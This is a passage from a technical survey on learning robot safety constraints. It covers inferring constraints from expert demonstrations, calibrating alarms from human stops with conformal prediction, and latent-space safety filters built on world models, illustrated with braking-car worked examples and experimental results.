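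Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. The car's state was its two position coordinates and its heading. It moved forward at 0.6 by default, and a disturbance could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at up to 1.5, while a sluggish version was limited to 0.7 for both. The agile car could therefore back away from the obstacle at 0.9, but the sluggish one at only 0.1, much slower than the disturbance could push it.

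For each car, the researchers trained experts using the obstacle's location, then collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. They ran the game for five rounds and compared the resulting constraint with a tube computed on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 points. The tube was almost the same as the obstacle for the agile car, but both the tube and the learned constraint were clearly larger than the obstacle for the sluggish car.

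This supports the main claim that the learned constraint depends on the machine, but the evidence for a close match is mostly visual. Qadri and colleagues also report accuracy, precision and recall over three training runs, but according to the caption, these scores compare the learned set with the obstacle, not the tube. The researchers attribute the errors to places the experts rarely visited. More demonstrations would have taken a lot of computation, because each task requires training a new policy in every round.

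### Moving the constraint to another machine

Because the learned constraint is a tube, it depends on the car's brakes. The failure set would apply to any machine, since the wall is in the same place for every car. Suppose a program learns the boundary from cars that brake at 7 m/s², which need 7.1 metres to stop from 10 m/s, and an engineer uses it to judge the present state of a car that brakes at 5 m/s². At 10 m/s and 8 metres from the wall, that car would count as safe even though it needs 10 metres to stop.

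Qadri and colleagues consider a more careful kind of transfer, in which a program trains a new policy for the new machine and treats the learned set as forbidden. For the braking car at 10 m/s, this gives:

| Brakes in the demonstrations | Brakes of the new car | Learned boundary | True boundary for the new car | Boundary after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop instantly | 5 m/s² | 0 m | 10 m | 10 m |
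| 7 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 7.1 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| 5 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 10 m | 7.1 m | 10 m |

In the last row, the new car keeps 2.9 metres more distance than it needs, because it has to stay within limits set for weaker brakes. Qadri and colleagues also expect needless caution in the second case, when a constraint moves from a moderately agile machine to a sluggish one, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions. From any state outside its own tube, the sluggish machine can stay outside that tube forever. That tube contains the more agile machine's, so the sluggish machine also stays out of the learned set, and retraining excludes no additional states.

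Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set itself by collecting demonstrations on several machines and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. The most agile machine then determines the result. With cars that brake at 5, 7 and 20 m/s², the boundary at 10 m/s would be 2.5 metres from the wall, so the method needs at least one very agile machine.

They also suggest learning constraints on features that don't depend on the dynamics. For the car, this could be the distance d alone. A driver who stops right in front of the wall has visited every distance down to 0 at some speed, so a constraint on d could forbid only the wall.

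### What demonstrations can never settle

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) ask which states a program can prove unsafe. They assume that the dynamics and the objective the expert minimizes are known, and that the expert's trajectories are optimal among the safe ones. Any trajectory that reaches the same goal with a lower value of the objective must therefore break the unknown constraint somewhere. For example, if a robot demonstrating the shortest safe path walks around an empty-looking patch of floor, the straight path across the patch contains at least one forbidden state.

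The program divides the space into cells and samples trajectories that score better on the task objective than the demonstrations. It then looks for labellings in which every demonstration passes through only safe cells and every sampled trajectory passes through at least one unsafe cell. The program proves a cell unsafe only if no consistent labelling marks it safe.

In one example, the space is a grid of 5 × 5 cells with a U-shaped unsafe region, which allows 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. The table shows how many remain:

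| Demonstrations | Using only the safe trajectories | Adding the inferred unsafe ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The expert's preferences therefore provide much information that the visited states alone do not. But no further demonstration could narrow the last three sets to one, because they differ in two cells and no task has a better path that goes through only one of those cells.

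Chou and colleagues also prove that, in general, the program can prove states unsafe only in an outer shell of the unsafe set, with thickness Δx, where Δx is the farthest the system can move in one step. An unsafe trajectory shows only that at least one of its states is unsafe. The program can identify which one only if all the others are known to be safe, so the unsafe state must be one step from a safe one. In continuous time, the shell shrinks to the boundary of the unsafe set.

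Often the program can't even learn the whole shell. If the expert minimizes path length, no shortcut passes through just one state next to a long straight edge, so the program can't prove that the states along that edge are unsafe. The program also learns less when the dynamics allow few alternative routes.

For a robot that starts outside the unsafe set, knowing the complete boundary would be enough, since the robot can't reach the interior without crossing the boundary. The limit is also consistent with Qadri and colleagues' theorem, which recovers the whole tube, including its interior. In that theorem, the expert would eventually visit every safe state, so any state missing from the data must be unsafe. Chou and colleagues assume only that the expert takes the optimal safe route to each goal, and that expert has no reason to visit most safe states.

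Prior knowledge about the form of the constraint can make learning much easier. In another test, a robot crossed hilly terrain where it would slip if the slope was too steep. Using the prior knowledge that only the slope mattered, the program recovered the exact limit, 0.05, from one demonstration.

Human experts rarely find the best route, so a trajectory with a slightly lower cost than the demonstration may still be safe. For people in a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90 per cent of the demonstration's. They assumed that the probability of it being unsafe fell from 1 at 90 per cent to 0 at 100 per cent. The learned map had larger errors than in their other tests.

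### From an inferred constraint to a barrier

An inferred constraint marks states as forbidden, but a safety filter must also determine which actions keep the system away from them. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) therefore uses the constraint to label training data for a barrier function. The paper builds on Qadri and colleagues' theorem. If the constraint is the tube, everything outside it is the recoverable set, which a barrier function should ideally describe.

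Yang and Sibai assume that the dynamics are known, along with a reference controller that pursues the task and ignores safety. The expert should depart from this controller only when safety requires it. In each round, the program simulates the reference controller with the current filter and trains a network to output 1 on the states it visits and −1 on the expert's states. It then runs the reference controller without the filter and labels a state unsafe if the network's output reaches a threshold δ. To save time, the program trains the barrier on these labels only in the last round. In earlier rounds, it tries actions from a grid, discards those that lead to a forbidden state, and picks the remaining action closest to the reference action.

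They compared the result with Lindemann and colleagues' method and with a barrier trained on the true labels. The table shows the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision or another violation:

| Task | Lindemann and colleagues | Inferred constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that moves in any direction | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car with fixed speed | 69.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
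| Quadrotor | 75.0% | 17.1% | 1.5% |

On the first task, Lindemann and colleagues' method avoided collisions mainly by being too cautious. It reached the goal in only 9.8 per cent of runs, compared with 80.6 per cent for the inferred constraint. Yang and Sibai also tested a method by Castañeda and colleagues that imitates the expert, simulates actions the expert is unlikely to take, and labels the resulting states unsafe. This method collided in 65.7 per cent of the quadrotor runs. When expert states lie close together, an unusual action often leads to a state next to one the expert visited, so the same area is labelled both safe and unsafe.

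These results favour using the expert's goal over treating everything unfamiliar as unsafe. Yang and Sibai say their barrier performs comparably to one trained on the true labels, but the quadrotor collided more than ten times as often with theirs. Part of the difference comes from the shortcut, since training the barrier in every round reduced the collision rate to 9.3 per cent. The tests also favoured the method, because the experts were simulated controllers that departed from the reference controller only when a barrier required it. If a human expert departs from the reference for comfort or out of habit, the program will treat the states he avoids as dangerous.

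The threshold δ is also hard to choose. Yang and Sibai found that performance depends strongly on it and used values from 0.3 to 0.6 for different tasks. They suggest trying several values and keeping the one that does best on validation data. Counting collisions in those data requires someone to recognise a failure, even if nobody can write down the failure set in advance.

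## What can be learned from people who label or stop unsafe behaviour?

A program that learns from demonstrations has to infer which states the expert avoided for safety. A person watching the robot can point out unsafe states directly, and people often recognise dangerous behaviour that nobody has managed to define. But their attention is limited, so the program has to learn from few judgements. Those judgements can also be ambiguous, because someone who calls a state unsafe may mean that the robot has failed, that it can no longer avoid failing, or only that its behaviour makes them nervous.

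### Labels, verdicts, stops and takeovers

People can give a program four kinds of signal:

| Signal | What the program learns | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a state | whether this state is unsafe | one answer per state |
| Verdict on a trajectory | whether the run contained an unsafe state somewhere | watching the run, one answer |
| Stop | roughly when the run became unsafe | constant attention, one key press |
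| Takeover | when the run became unsafe and what to do instead | constant attention and the skill to steer |

A one-minute run at 20 decisions per second has 1,200 states, so labelling each one is rarely practical. People can judge whether behaviour is safe, or say when it should stop, while watching a recording or a simulation, but they can take over only while the robot is moving.

Human signals are also unreliable. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) notes that people give feedback late, sometimes fail to give it, and may leave before training ends. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends emergency stops only as a supplement to other feedback, because they are rare and carry little information. That advice concerns learning what a robot should do, which takes more information than learning when to raise an alarm.

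The most can be learned from takeovers, in which a person interrupts the robot and controls it themselves. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) trains a network to give the person's action a value of 1 and the interrupted action a value of −1. The usual recursion of reinforcement learning, with no reward, spreads these values to other states, and the policy also learns to imitate the person. A four-legged robot and a wheeled one each learned a task in the real world within 15 minutes, one of them using raw camera images.

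Learning from takeovers produces a policy rather than a safe set, but takeovers also provide information about states. If the person saves the robot, the state was recoverable, whereas a stop ends the run without showing whether the robot could have been saved. Late reactions are a weakness because Peng and colleagues treat uninterrupted actions as acceptable. Their robots act every 0.2 seconds, so if a person needs half a second to react, two or three bad actions count as acceptable.

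### Conformal calibration

If a person has stopped 25 of a robot's runs, an engineer can use *conformal calibration* to set an alarm's threshold so that it misses at most 20 per cent of the situations in which this person would stop the robot. The method requires no assumption about how the dangerous states are distributed.

Each of the 25 dangerous states has a score, and a low score means that the state resembles known dangerous states. If a 26th dangerous state comes from the same source, and the order of the 26 states carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 26. The chance that it is no higher than the 21st smallest of the old scores is therefore at least 21/26, or 80.8 per cent. An alarm that sounds at or below that 21st score misses at most 19.2 per cent of such states on average.

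For N past states and a tolerated miss rate ε, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, with

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With N = 25 and ε = 0.2, the formula gives 20.8, so k is 21. The lowest miss rate that 25 states can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8 per cent, which requires the largest of the 25 scores. A stricter limit would require a 26th score, which doesn't exist, so the alarm would have to sound everywhere.

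*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) examines whether 30 dangerous examples are enough to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5 per cent. If a fixed alarm catches all 30, that is weak evidence, because an alarm with a true miss rate of 5 per cent would do so 21 per cent of the time. Conformal calibration can still guarantee 5 per cent, because the lowest miss rate it can guarantee with 30 examples is 1/31, or about 3.2 per cent. This guarantee is weaker than an ordinary statistical proof because it holds on average over many sets of examples, not for the particular set the engineer has.

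### From flagged states to a warning region

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, build such an alarm from stops. A person watches runs of a fixed policy and ends each one that becomes unsafe. The program keeps the last state of every stopped run and proceeds as follows:

1. For each flagged state, it computes the distance to the nearest other flagged state.
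2. It sorts these distances and takes the k-th smallest as the radius r.
3. It sounds the alarm whenever the robot comes within r of any flagged state.

With ordinary distances, the warning region is a set of balls of radius r around the flagged states. Strictly, the ranking argument should also allow the new state to be the nearest neighbour of an old one. Leaving this out can only lengthen the distances in the first step, so it can make the region too large but never too small. The program can therefore compute r in advance, without setting aside any flagged states for calibration.

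Suppose an observer stops four runs of the braking car, all at 10 m/s, at 9, 10, 12 and 15 metres from the wall. The distances to the nearest other flagged state are 1, 1, 2 and 3 metres. For a miss rate of 40 per cent, k is 3 and r is 2 metres, so at this speed the alarm sounds between 7 and 17 metres from the wall.

The region leaves out the state where the car is at 5 metres, even though the car can no longer avoid failure there. This does no harm with the original driver, because the car passes through the region before it reaches 5 metres. But it means the region covers only the states where this policy first gets into trouble, rather than all dangerous states.

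To reduce false alarms, Feldman and colleagues also use states from runs that nobody stopped. The score becomes the squared distance to the nearest flagged state minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one. If the car's safe states at 10 m/s are at 18 and 20 metres, the region now covers everything closer than 12.3 metres, including the last few metres before the wall. The guaranteed limit on the miss rate is still 40 per cent, whatever measure of distance is used. However, a poor measure causes more false alarms, and there is no guaranteed limit on those.

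The guarantee for single states also holds for whole runs. If the alarm stays silent throughout an unsafe run, it must have been silent at the state where the person would have stopped, which happens with probability at most ε. If the policy becomes unsafe in a share β of its runs, at most εβ of all runs become unsafe without a warning. However, an alarm that sounds only when the person would have stopped the run still counts as a success, even if it is too late to act on.

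### Tests on simulated quadcopters

In the first test, a quadcopter with nine state variables flew to a goal in a room with four obstacles that its controller had no information about. It crashed in 52 per cent of the demonstration flights. A program, rather than a person, supplied the labels by ending each flight on collision. With 25 crashes and ε = 0.2, the guarantee would allow about 10 per cent of flights, or five in 50, to crash without warning. The quadcopter had no collisions in 50 test flights with the alarm.

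Over 20 repetitions with new data, the average share of crashes without a warning stayed within the limit. The method gave about as few false alarms as a random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees, and fewer than neural networks and support vector machines. The other classifiers needed 10 of the 25 crashes set aside for calibration.

The second test used a neural network that steered a quadcopter through a gate from camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. The program compressed each image into a latent and measured distances between latents. In each of 20 random splits, it used 30 stopped flights to set the alarm and the other 15 to test it. The alarm's average miss rate stayed below ε for every kind of latent tried. Because the test used one annotator and one simulated room, it provides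 little evidence about other people's judgements or other places.

### What the guarantee covers

The miss rate is an average over repeated draws of the flagged states. For a simpler variant that sets aside separate data for calibration, the variation in the true rate between draws can be calculated exactly. With 25 states and the 21st smallest score, the true rate exceeds 20 per cent in about 42 per cent of draws. This figure is only a guide to the method of Feldman and colleagues, which reuses its data, but their simulations with 30 flagged states also show some variation around the average. More flagged states reduce this variation.

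The new errors must also arise under the same policy, starting conditions, surroundings and labeller as the old ones. If a tenth of the errors shift to other kinds of state, whatever the cause, the theory allows a miss rate of 20 per cent to grow to about 38. The alarm can handle a change in how common each kind of crash is, but not a kind absent from the labelled flights. In one test with ε = 0.05, all the labelled flights had started on one side of the room, and the alarm missed far more crashes when the quadcopter started on the other side. When a quarter of the labelled flights came from that other side, the miss rate stayed near 5 per cent whatever the mix of starting positions.

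A change of policy is more dangerous, because the obvious way to use the region is to make the controller avoid it. Suppose the car's flagged states are all at 10 m/s, and a new controller avoids them by approaching the wall at 20 m/s and crashes. The alarm sounds only inside the region, so it misses this crash and any other error the new controller makes outside it.

Feldman and colleagues therefore keep the original policy until its planned path enters the region. A backup controller then steers towards the nearest recorded flight that was safe and stayed outside the region. They compared this with three alternatives in 50 flights each, with ε = 0.1:

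| Controller | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 52% |
| Backup controller after an alarm | 14% |
| Region as a nearly hard constraint | 32% |
| Region as a milder penalty | 30% |
| Safety critic with recovery policy | 50% |

With the constraint or the penalty, the remaining crashes clustered at the corners of the obstacles. The safety critic came from Recovery RL but was trained only on the recorded data. This puts the critic at a disadvantage in the comparison, because Thananjeyan and colleagues used hundreds of failures and continued training during operation.

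The backup controller has no guarantee of its own. If every alarm led to a rescue, about 5 per cent of flights would crash, but in this test 14 per cent did. Over 20 repetitions with new data, the average crash rate was close to the expected rate.

The last test used a real quadcopter. One of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and flagged 52, for instance because the quadcopter passed too close to a table or tried to fly through a ladder. With ε = 0.096, the expected share of unsafe flights was 0.52 × 0.096, or 5 per cent. The quadcopter then made 30 real flights, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. It flew higher over the table and avoided the ladder, but its state occasionally crossed the warning threshold, which never happened in simulation. In one flight it headed for the middle of the ladder before turning aside. The real flights were compared only with simulated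 flights of the original policy, so they show that the method works on hardware but don't measure how much safer it made the quadcopter.

### What does a stop mean?

The calibrated alarm reproduces the labels, whatever they mean. Suppose the car coasts towards the wall at 10 m/s and four observers stop it at different times:

| When the observer stops the run | Distance | Class | Result of full braking from there |
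|---|---|---|---|
| when the approach feels too fast | 25 m | truly safe | stops 15 m from the wall |
| at the last chance to avoid a crash | 10 m | recoverable, on the boundary | stops at the wall |
| when a crash looks certain | 6 m | doomed | hits the wall at 6.3 m/s |
| after the crash | below 0 m | failed | – |

All four observers could get an alarm with the same guaranteed miss rate, but only the first two alarms would help the driver. Reaction time also shifts the boundary. If an observer decides at 10 metres and presses the key 0.3 seconds later, the flagged state is at 7 metres and is doomed.

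Feldman and colleagues suggest that engineers can correct late labels by flagging a state from several time steps before the failure, but the right number of steps depends on speed. A coasting car's last chance to avoid a crash by braking comes one second before impact at 10 m/s and two seconds before at 20 m/s.

People often stop a robot while it can still recover by itself. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, showed people a simulated robot driving towards an obstacle and asked them to intervene in time to prevent a crash. In 397 of the 440 interventions, the robot could still have avoided the obstacle by itself.

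McPherson and colleagues explain such stops by assuming that the person estimates a safety value from their own idea of how the robot moves and intervenes when that value falls to a personal margin μ, with some noise. The program computes value functions for robots of different agility and picks the one whose values vary least across the person's stops.

Comparing where a person intervenes to stop a car at several speeds can reveal why they are cautious. Suppose one observer believes the car brakes at only 2.5 m/s², while another knows it brakes at 5 m/s² but wants 10 metres to spare. At 10 m/s, both intervene 20 metres from an obstacle. At 5 m/s, the first intervenes at 5 metres and the second at 12.5 metres.

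Eleven participants then supervised teams of robots that overlooked an obstacle 20 per cent of the time. People intervened needlessly 12.5 times per trial when the robots turned away only at the edge of the true safe set, and 7.3 times when the robots respected the learned set. A fixed rule that treated each obstacle as twice its size reduced this to 4.7, though the difference between 7.3 and 4.7 was not statistically significant. The experiment supports the idea that robots should respect people's safety margins, but not the idea that they need to learn each person's margin.

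A stop also depends on what the observer expects the robot to do next. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, somebody who trusts the driver lets the car continue, while somebody who thinks he is asleep stops it. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, include this in their model:

P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α × expected discounted danger under the policy).

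The factor α and the discount factor γ describe how cautious the observer is. Suppose α is 1 and a single violation of cost 1 lies 20 steps ahead. The probability that the observer stops the robot at the current step is 11 per cent if γ is 0.9 and 42 per cent if γ is 0.97. The program can infer the hidden danger from these stops.

Poletti and colleagues asked 100 volunteers when they would stop a simulated robot. In three of the four episodes presented, the median answer was close to the model's for at least one of four values of γ. This test is lenient because the researchers could pick the best γ for each episode afterwards.

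If people disagree about what is unsafe, pooling their labels can hide the disagreement. Feldman and colleagues propose building a region from each person's stops and checking whether it covers a fraction of about 1 − ε of the other person's stops. If it doesn't, engineers can keep the regions separate or sound the alarm when the state is in either one.

A program can also keep the safe set fixed and learn only how early to intervene. Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, do this for a joystick that pushes back when the operator steers towards danger. The operator replays a drive and corrects the force at a few moments. The program uses these corrections to learn the gains of a control barrier condition, and the gains can differ between pedestrians and walls. Because the safe set stays fixed, a preference for early warnings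 doesn't cause safe states to be classed as unsafe.

### Which state was to blame?

Labelling a whole run unsafe doesn't identify which of its states were unsafe. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), the evaluator labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state, so a safe label means that every state in the segment is safe.

In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its states. But for 500 states with a probability of 0.99 each, the product is below 1 per cent, and training on such tiny numbers is unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every state the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier. With enough data, its output for a state is

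(appearances in safe segments) / (appearances in all segments),

and the program treats the state as unsafe if this falls below one half.

A state's label depends on how well the policy drives after reaching it. Suppose every run of the car passes through the state at 25 metres and 10 m/s, from which the car could easily stop. If 60 of 100 runs crash, the state scores 0.4 and counts as unsafe, but if 40 crash, it scores 0.6 and counts as safe. Unsafe states never appear in safe segments, so with enough data, labelling errors only make the program too cautious. These errors are certain to disappear only when each segment is a single state.

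Some of these errors are useful for recovery. Suppose the evaluator objects only to actual crashes. Every run through a doomed state ends in a crash, so if the segments are long enough to include the crash, the doomed states also score 0. The classifier then marks them as unsafe although nobody labelled them. With single-state segments, it would learn only the failure set.

In the experiments, a script that knew the true costs stood in for people. With whole-episode verdicts, a simulated walking robot earned an average return of 2,783, compared with 2,947 for the best run of a program that knew the costs. On a driving task where the program overestimated the danger more, the figures were 9.4 and 14.3. Chirra and colleagues had to go back to labelling single states for tasks with small obstacles and for motorway driving. On the motorway, the untrained policy was so dangerous that every long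 segment would have been labelled unsafe, leaving the program no safe examples from which to learn the boundary.

### Asking fewer questions

A program can ask a human evaluator fewer questions by asking only about what is new. Chirra and colleagues group similar states and show the evaluator a run only if it contains enough states from groups not shown before. The questions become rarer as the policy stabilises. In their comparison, this method used about 1,950 questions and worked better than random or uncertainty-based selection with a budget of 2,000.

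*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) uses the order of states within a run to reduce the number of labels needed. A state is labelled reversible if the robot can get back to where it started without help. Once a robot has knocked its object off the table, every later state is irreversible too, so each run has at most one boundary between reversible and irreversible states. The program requests a label for the middle state, infers the labels for one half of the run, and repeats the process on the other half. A run of 500 steps needs about nine requests instead of 500.

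In a simulated maze with trenches, Xie and colleagues needed 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. Two simulated manipulation tasks needed 1,021 and 2,083 labels. They acknowledge that thousands of labels are still a lot. The robot used the learned classifier to decide when to call for help, which happened about 100 times in 3 million steps. In the maze, the classifier marked everything away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the robot could have returned from. This didn't cause problems in this task, but it would matter if the goal moved.

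The same search works for doomed states in a system without disturbances, because a doomed state can lead only to other doomed states or to failure. It doesn't work for discomfort or marginal safety, because a run can enter and leave those states several times, and a search that assumes a single crossing would mislabel some of them. For example, a car 15 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s is only marginally safe, but it is truly safe again once it has braked to a stop 5 metres from the wall. Doomed states are also harder for a person to identify than an object that has fallen off a table, because the person must judge from a recording whether any manoeuvre could still have saved the car.

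## Can a safe set be learned from camera images?

When a robot spills a bag of sweets, the failure is easy to see but hard to describe in positions and speeds. The state would have to include the shape of the bag and the position of every sweet, most of which are hidden, and an engineer would have to model how the bag bends and the sweets slide. Even a simple obstacle can be missing from the state. A robot's own sensors measure its position and speed, but a box left in its way appears only in the camera image.

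In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore estimate the recoverable set from the latents of camera images rather than from a hand-written state.

### World models

A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings how a scene changes when the robot acts. It has two main parts:

- The encoder, z = E(o), turns an observation o into a latent z. The observation usually combines camera images with measurements of the robot's own position.
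- The dynamics model, z′ = f(z, u), predicts the next latent from the present latent and the action.

Many world models also have a decoder, which turns a latent back into an image so that people can inspect the predictions.

Training the world model requires recorded images and actions but no safety labels. The program predicts the latent that follows a recorded action and compares it with the latent of the next recorded image. Tabbara and colleagues describe two common designs. DreamerV3 trains its encoder from scratch, while DINO-WM uses an encoder already trained on a large image collection and trains only the dynamics.

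A single image is often not enough. A photograph of the braking car 8 metres from the wall looks the same whether the car is moving at 8 m/s and can still stop, or at 10 m/s and can't. World models therefore use several recent images or carry a memory from one step to the next.

### From labelled images to a filter

Nakamura and colleagues' *latent safety filter* combines a world model with the safety value function:

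1. Engineers record the robot in many situations, including failures, and train the world model on the recordings.
2. People label recorded images as failed or not failed, for example by checking whether any sweets have fallen out.
3. A classifier ℓ(z) learns to output a negative number for failed images and a positive one for the rest. It takes the place of the clearance.
4. The program practises in *imagined rollouts*, in which the world model predicts the result of each action and the real robot never moves. It uses the discounted safety Bellman equation to learn a value function and a safety policy that keeps the value as high as possible.
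5. On the real robot, the filter encodes the current image and estimates the value after the proposed action. If this value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

People only have to recognise failures that have already happened, and the value function identifies the states from which failure can't be avoided. But the safety policy is itself learned, so the proof for backup sets doesn't apply, because it requires a fallback that is known to work.

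The first test used a simulated car moving at constant speed, a problem that can be solved almost exactly on a grid. After training on 2,000 recordings of random steering, the filter reached an F1 score of 0.982, where 1 means it classified every state correctly. In another simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a green block without knocking over red ones. The latent filter was the safest method tested and still let the arm do its task.

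A real arm then had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The filter also worked when a person steered the arm and when the bag was a different colour, but it occasionally let one or two sweets fall out. The researchers say on the project page that this is largely because the cameras can't show where the sweets lie inside the bag. The filter failed more badly when the bag's open end was out of view.

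### Why yes-or-no labels make a poor barrier

This filter switches abruptly to its safety policy, which can prevent the robot from finishing its task. A barrier filter would correct actions gradually, but Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues found in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) that the learned value function is unsuitable for such a filter.

In the braking car example, suppose the classifier outputs 1 for every state that has not failed and −1 for every failed state. Without discounting, V is then 1 in every recoverable state and −1 in every doomed one. At 10 m/s, the value is 1 both 100 metres and 10.1 metres from the wall, whereas a value based on distance would fall from 90 to 0.1 between those points. A barrier filter limits how fast the value may fall, but here the value doesn't fall until the car is about to become doomed, so the filter acts as late as a switch.

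Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove that a smooth classifier gives a smooth value function. Let ℓ change by at most L_ℓ per unit of distance between states, and let one step of the dynamics stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most L_f. If γL_f < 1, the value function changes by at most

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}

per unit of distance. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a steep classifier always causes trouble. The condition is also strict. For the braking car, measured in metres and metres per second with steps of 0.1 seconds, L_f is about 1.05, so γ would have to be below about 0.95.

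To fix this, they add a training term that keeps the classifier's slope close to a chosen value on straight lines between failed and unfailed latents. The term needs no extra labels. In a car simulation, it cut the classifier's largest jump in one time step from 1.2 to 0.17 without reducing its accuracy.

The value function's second weakness was that it had learned mainly from the safety policy's cautious actions, while a barrier filter has to evaluate the task policy's actions. The researchers therefore generated half of the imagined rollouts with a policy that pursues the task.

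The resulting filter, LatentCBF, samples thousands of actions, discards those that would not preserve a fixed share of the current value, and chooses the remaining action closest to the proposed one. It can check 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds because its value function scores each action directly. Predicting every outcome with the world model would exceed the computer's memory at 50 actions.

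The researchers returned to the Skittles bag, this time with a task policy that had learned both safe and unsafe ways of lifting it. The table shows the results of 60 runs per system:

| System | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter, smooth classifier (LatentCBF) | 0% | 20% | 80% |

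With an ordinary classifier, the barrier filter was no better than the switch. All three filters prevented every spill, but after 60 runs without a spill, the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent.

### When the world model is wrong

The value function learns from the world model's predictions, so it also learns their errors. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that a filter can confidently classify an unfamiliar danger as safe. Their filter, UNISafe, compares the predictions of several networks and treats a latent as a failure if the predictions differ too much, much as Eisele and colleagues' method does.

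Networks can also agree on a wrong answer. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery region that made the car 1.5 times as fast. The networks disagreed no more inside this region than outside it, and UNISafe let the car hit an obstacle. Another filter adjusted its threshold by checking whether the value function was consistent with its own later estimates. It also failed, because the value function had learned from the same wrong model.

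Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. At each step, their filter compares the latent that the world model predicted with the latent of the image that arrived. Recent errors determine a radius r, which grows when an error exceeds it and can shrink again when predictions are accurate. The filter then uses the lowest value near the next predicted latent ẑ:

V_cautious = min of V(z) over all z within distance r of ẑ.

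On the slippery patch, the radius grew quickly and the filter steered the car away in time.

The method can respond to a prediction error only after it occurs. Suppose the braking car's world model was trained on dry roads and the road is now wet. The model predicts that full braking for a tenth of a second will reduce the speed by 0.5 m/s, but the speed falls by only 0.25 m/s, and the filter can detect the difference. While the car coasts, however, the predictions are correct, so the filter can't detect the wet road until the car brakes, which may be too late.

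In one test, a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded motions, some of which would have thrown the tomato elsewhere. When the filters received images that were ten steps old, Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. In a simulation where the arm carried a globe past a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures under such disturbances but often stalled, while Cao and Bansal's filter completed the task most often.

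Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but not how often the robot fails. The limit is also loose: with the settings for the tomato test, it allows the error to exceed the radius in 45 per cent of the steps, plus an amount that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it holds with a probability of only 75 per cent.

Some outcomes depend on things that no image shows. When a robot slides a fried egg onto a plate, whether the egg flips over can depend on its mass and the oil on the spatula. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, treat these hidden factors as an opponent, as in the pursuit games behind reachability. The opponent chooses the worst next latent from a calibrated set around the world model's prediction. The set excludes latents unlike any in the training data, since otherwise the opponent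 could choose impossible accidents and make the filter far too cautious. On a real robot arm, this method reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent.

### When the latent leaves out the danger

A filter can't react to an obstacle that the encoder has left out of the latent. This can happen because a world model's encoder learns to make the next latent predictable, and it can do that well while discarding information that matters for safety. If two states have the same latent, the filter must treat every action the same way in both. For example, if the braking car's latent contained its distance but not its speed, a filter that intervened at 8 metres and 10 m/s would also have to intervene at 8 metres and 8 m/s.

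Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) explain in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that a barrier function on latents needs two margins to guarantee anything about the real system. One covers errors in the latent dynamics. The other, the *fibre defect*, is how far the safety value can fall from a chosen reference state to another state with the same latent. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the wall at a speed between 10 and 20 m/s, and the latent contains only the distance. The safety value is 10 metres at 10 m/s but −20 metres at 20 m/s, so with the 10 m/s state as the reference, the defect is 30 metres.

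Calculating the defect requires the true states, which camera recordings don't provide. Mootz and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only recorded transitions with safety labels. A transition is a *hazard* if the action, followed by the backup policy, leads to failure, and safe otherwise. They group similar latents and actions into cells and define the *overlap* as

overlap = (safe transitions in cells that also contain a hazard) / (all safe transitions).

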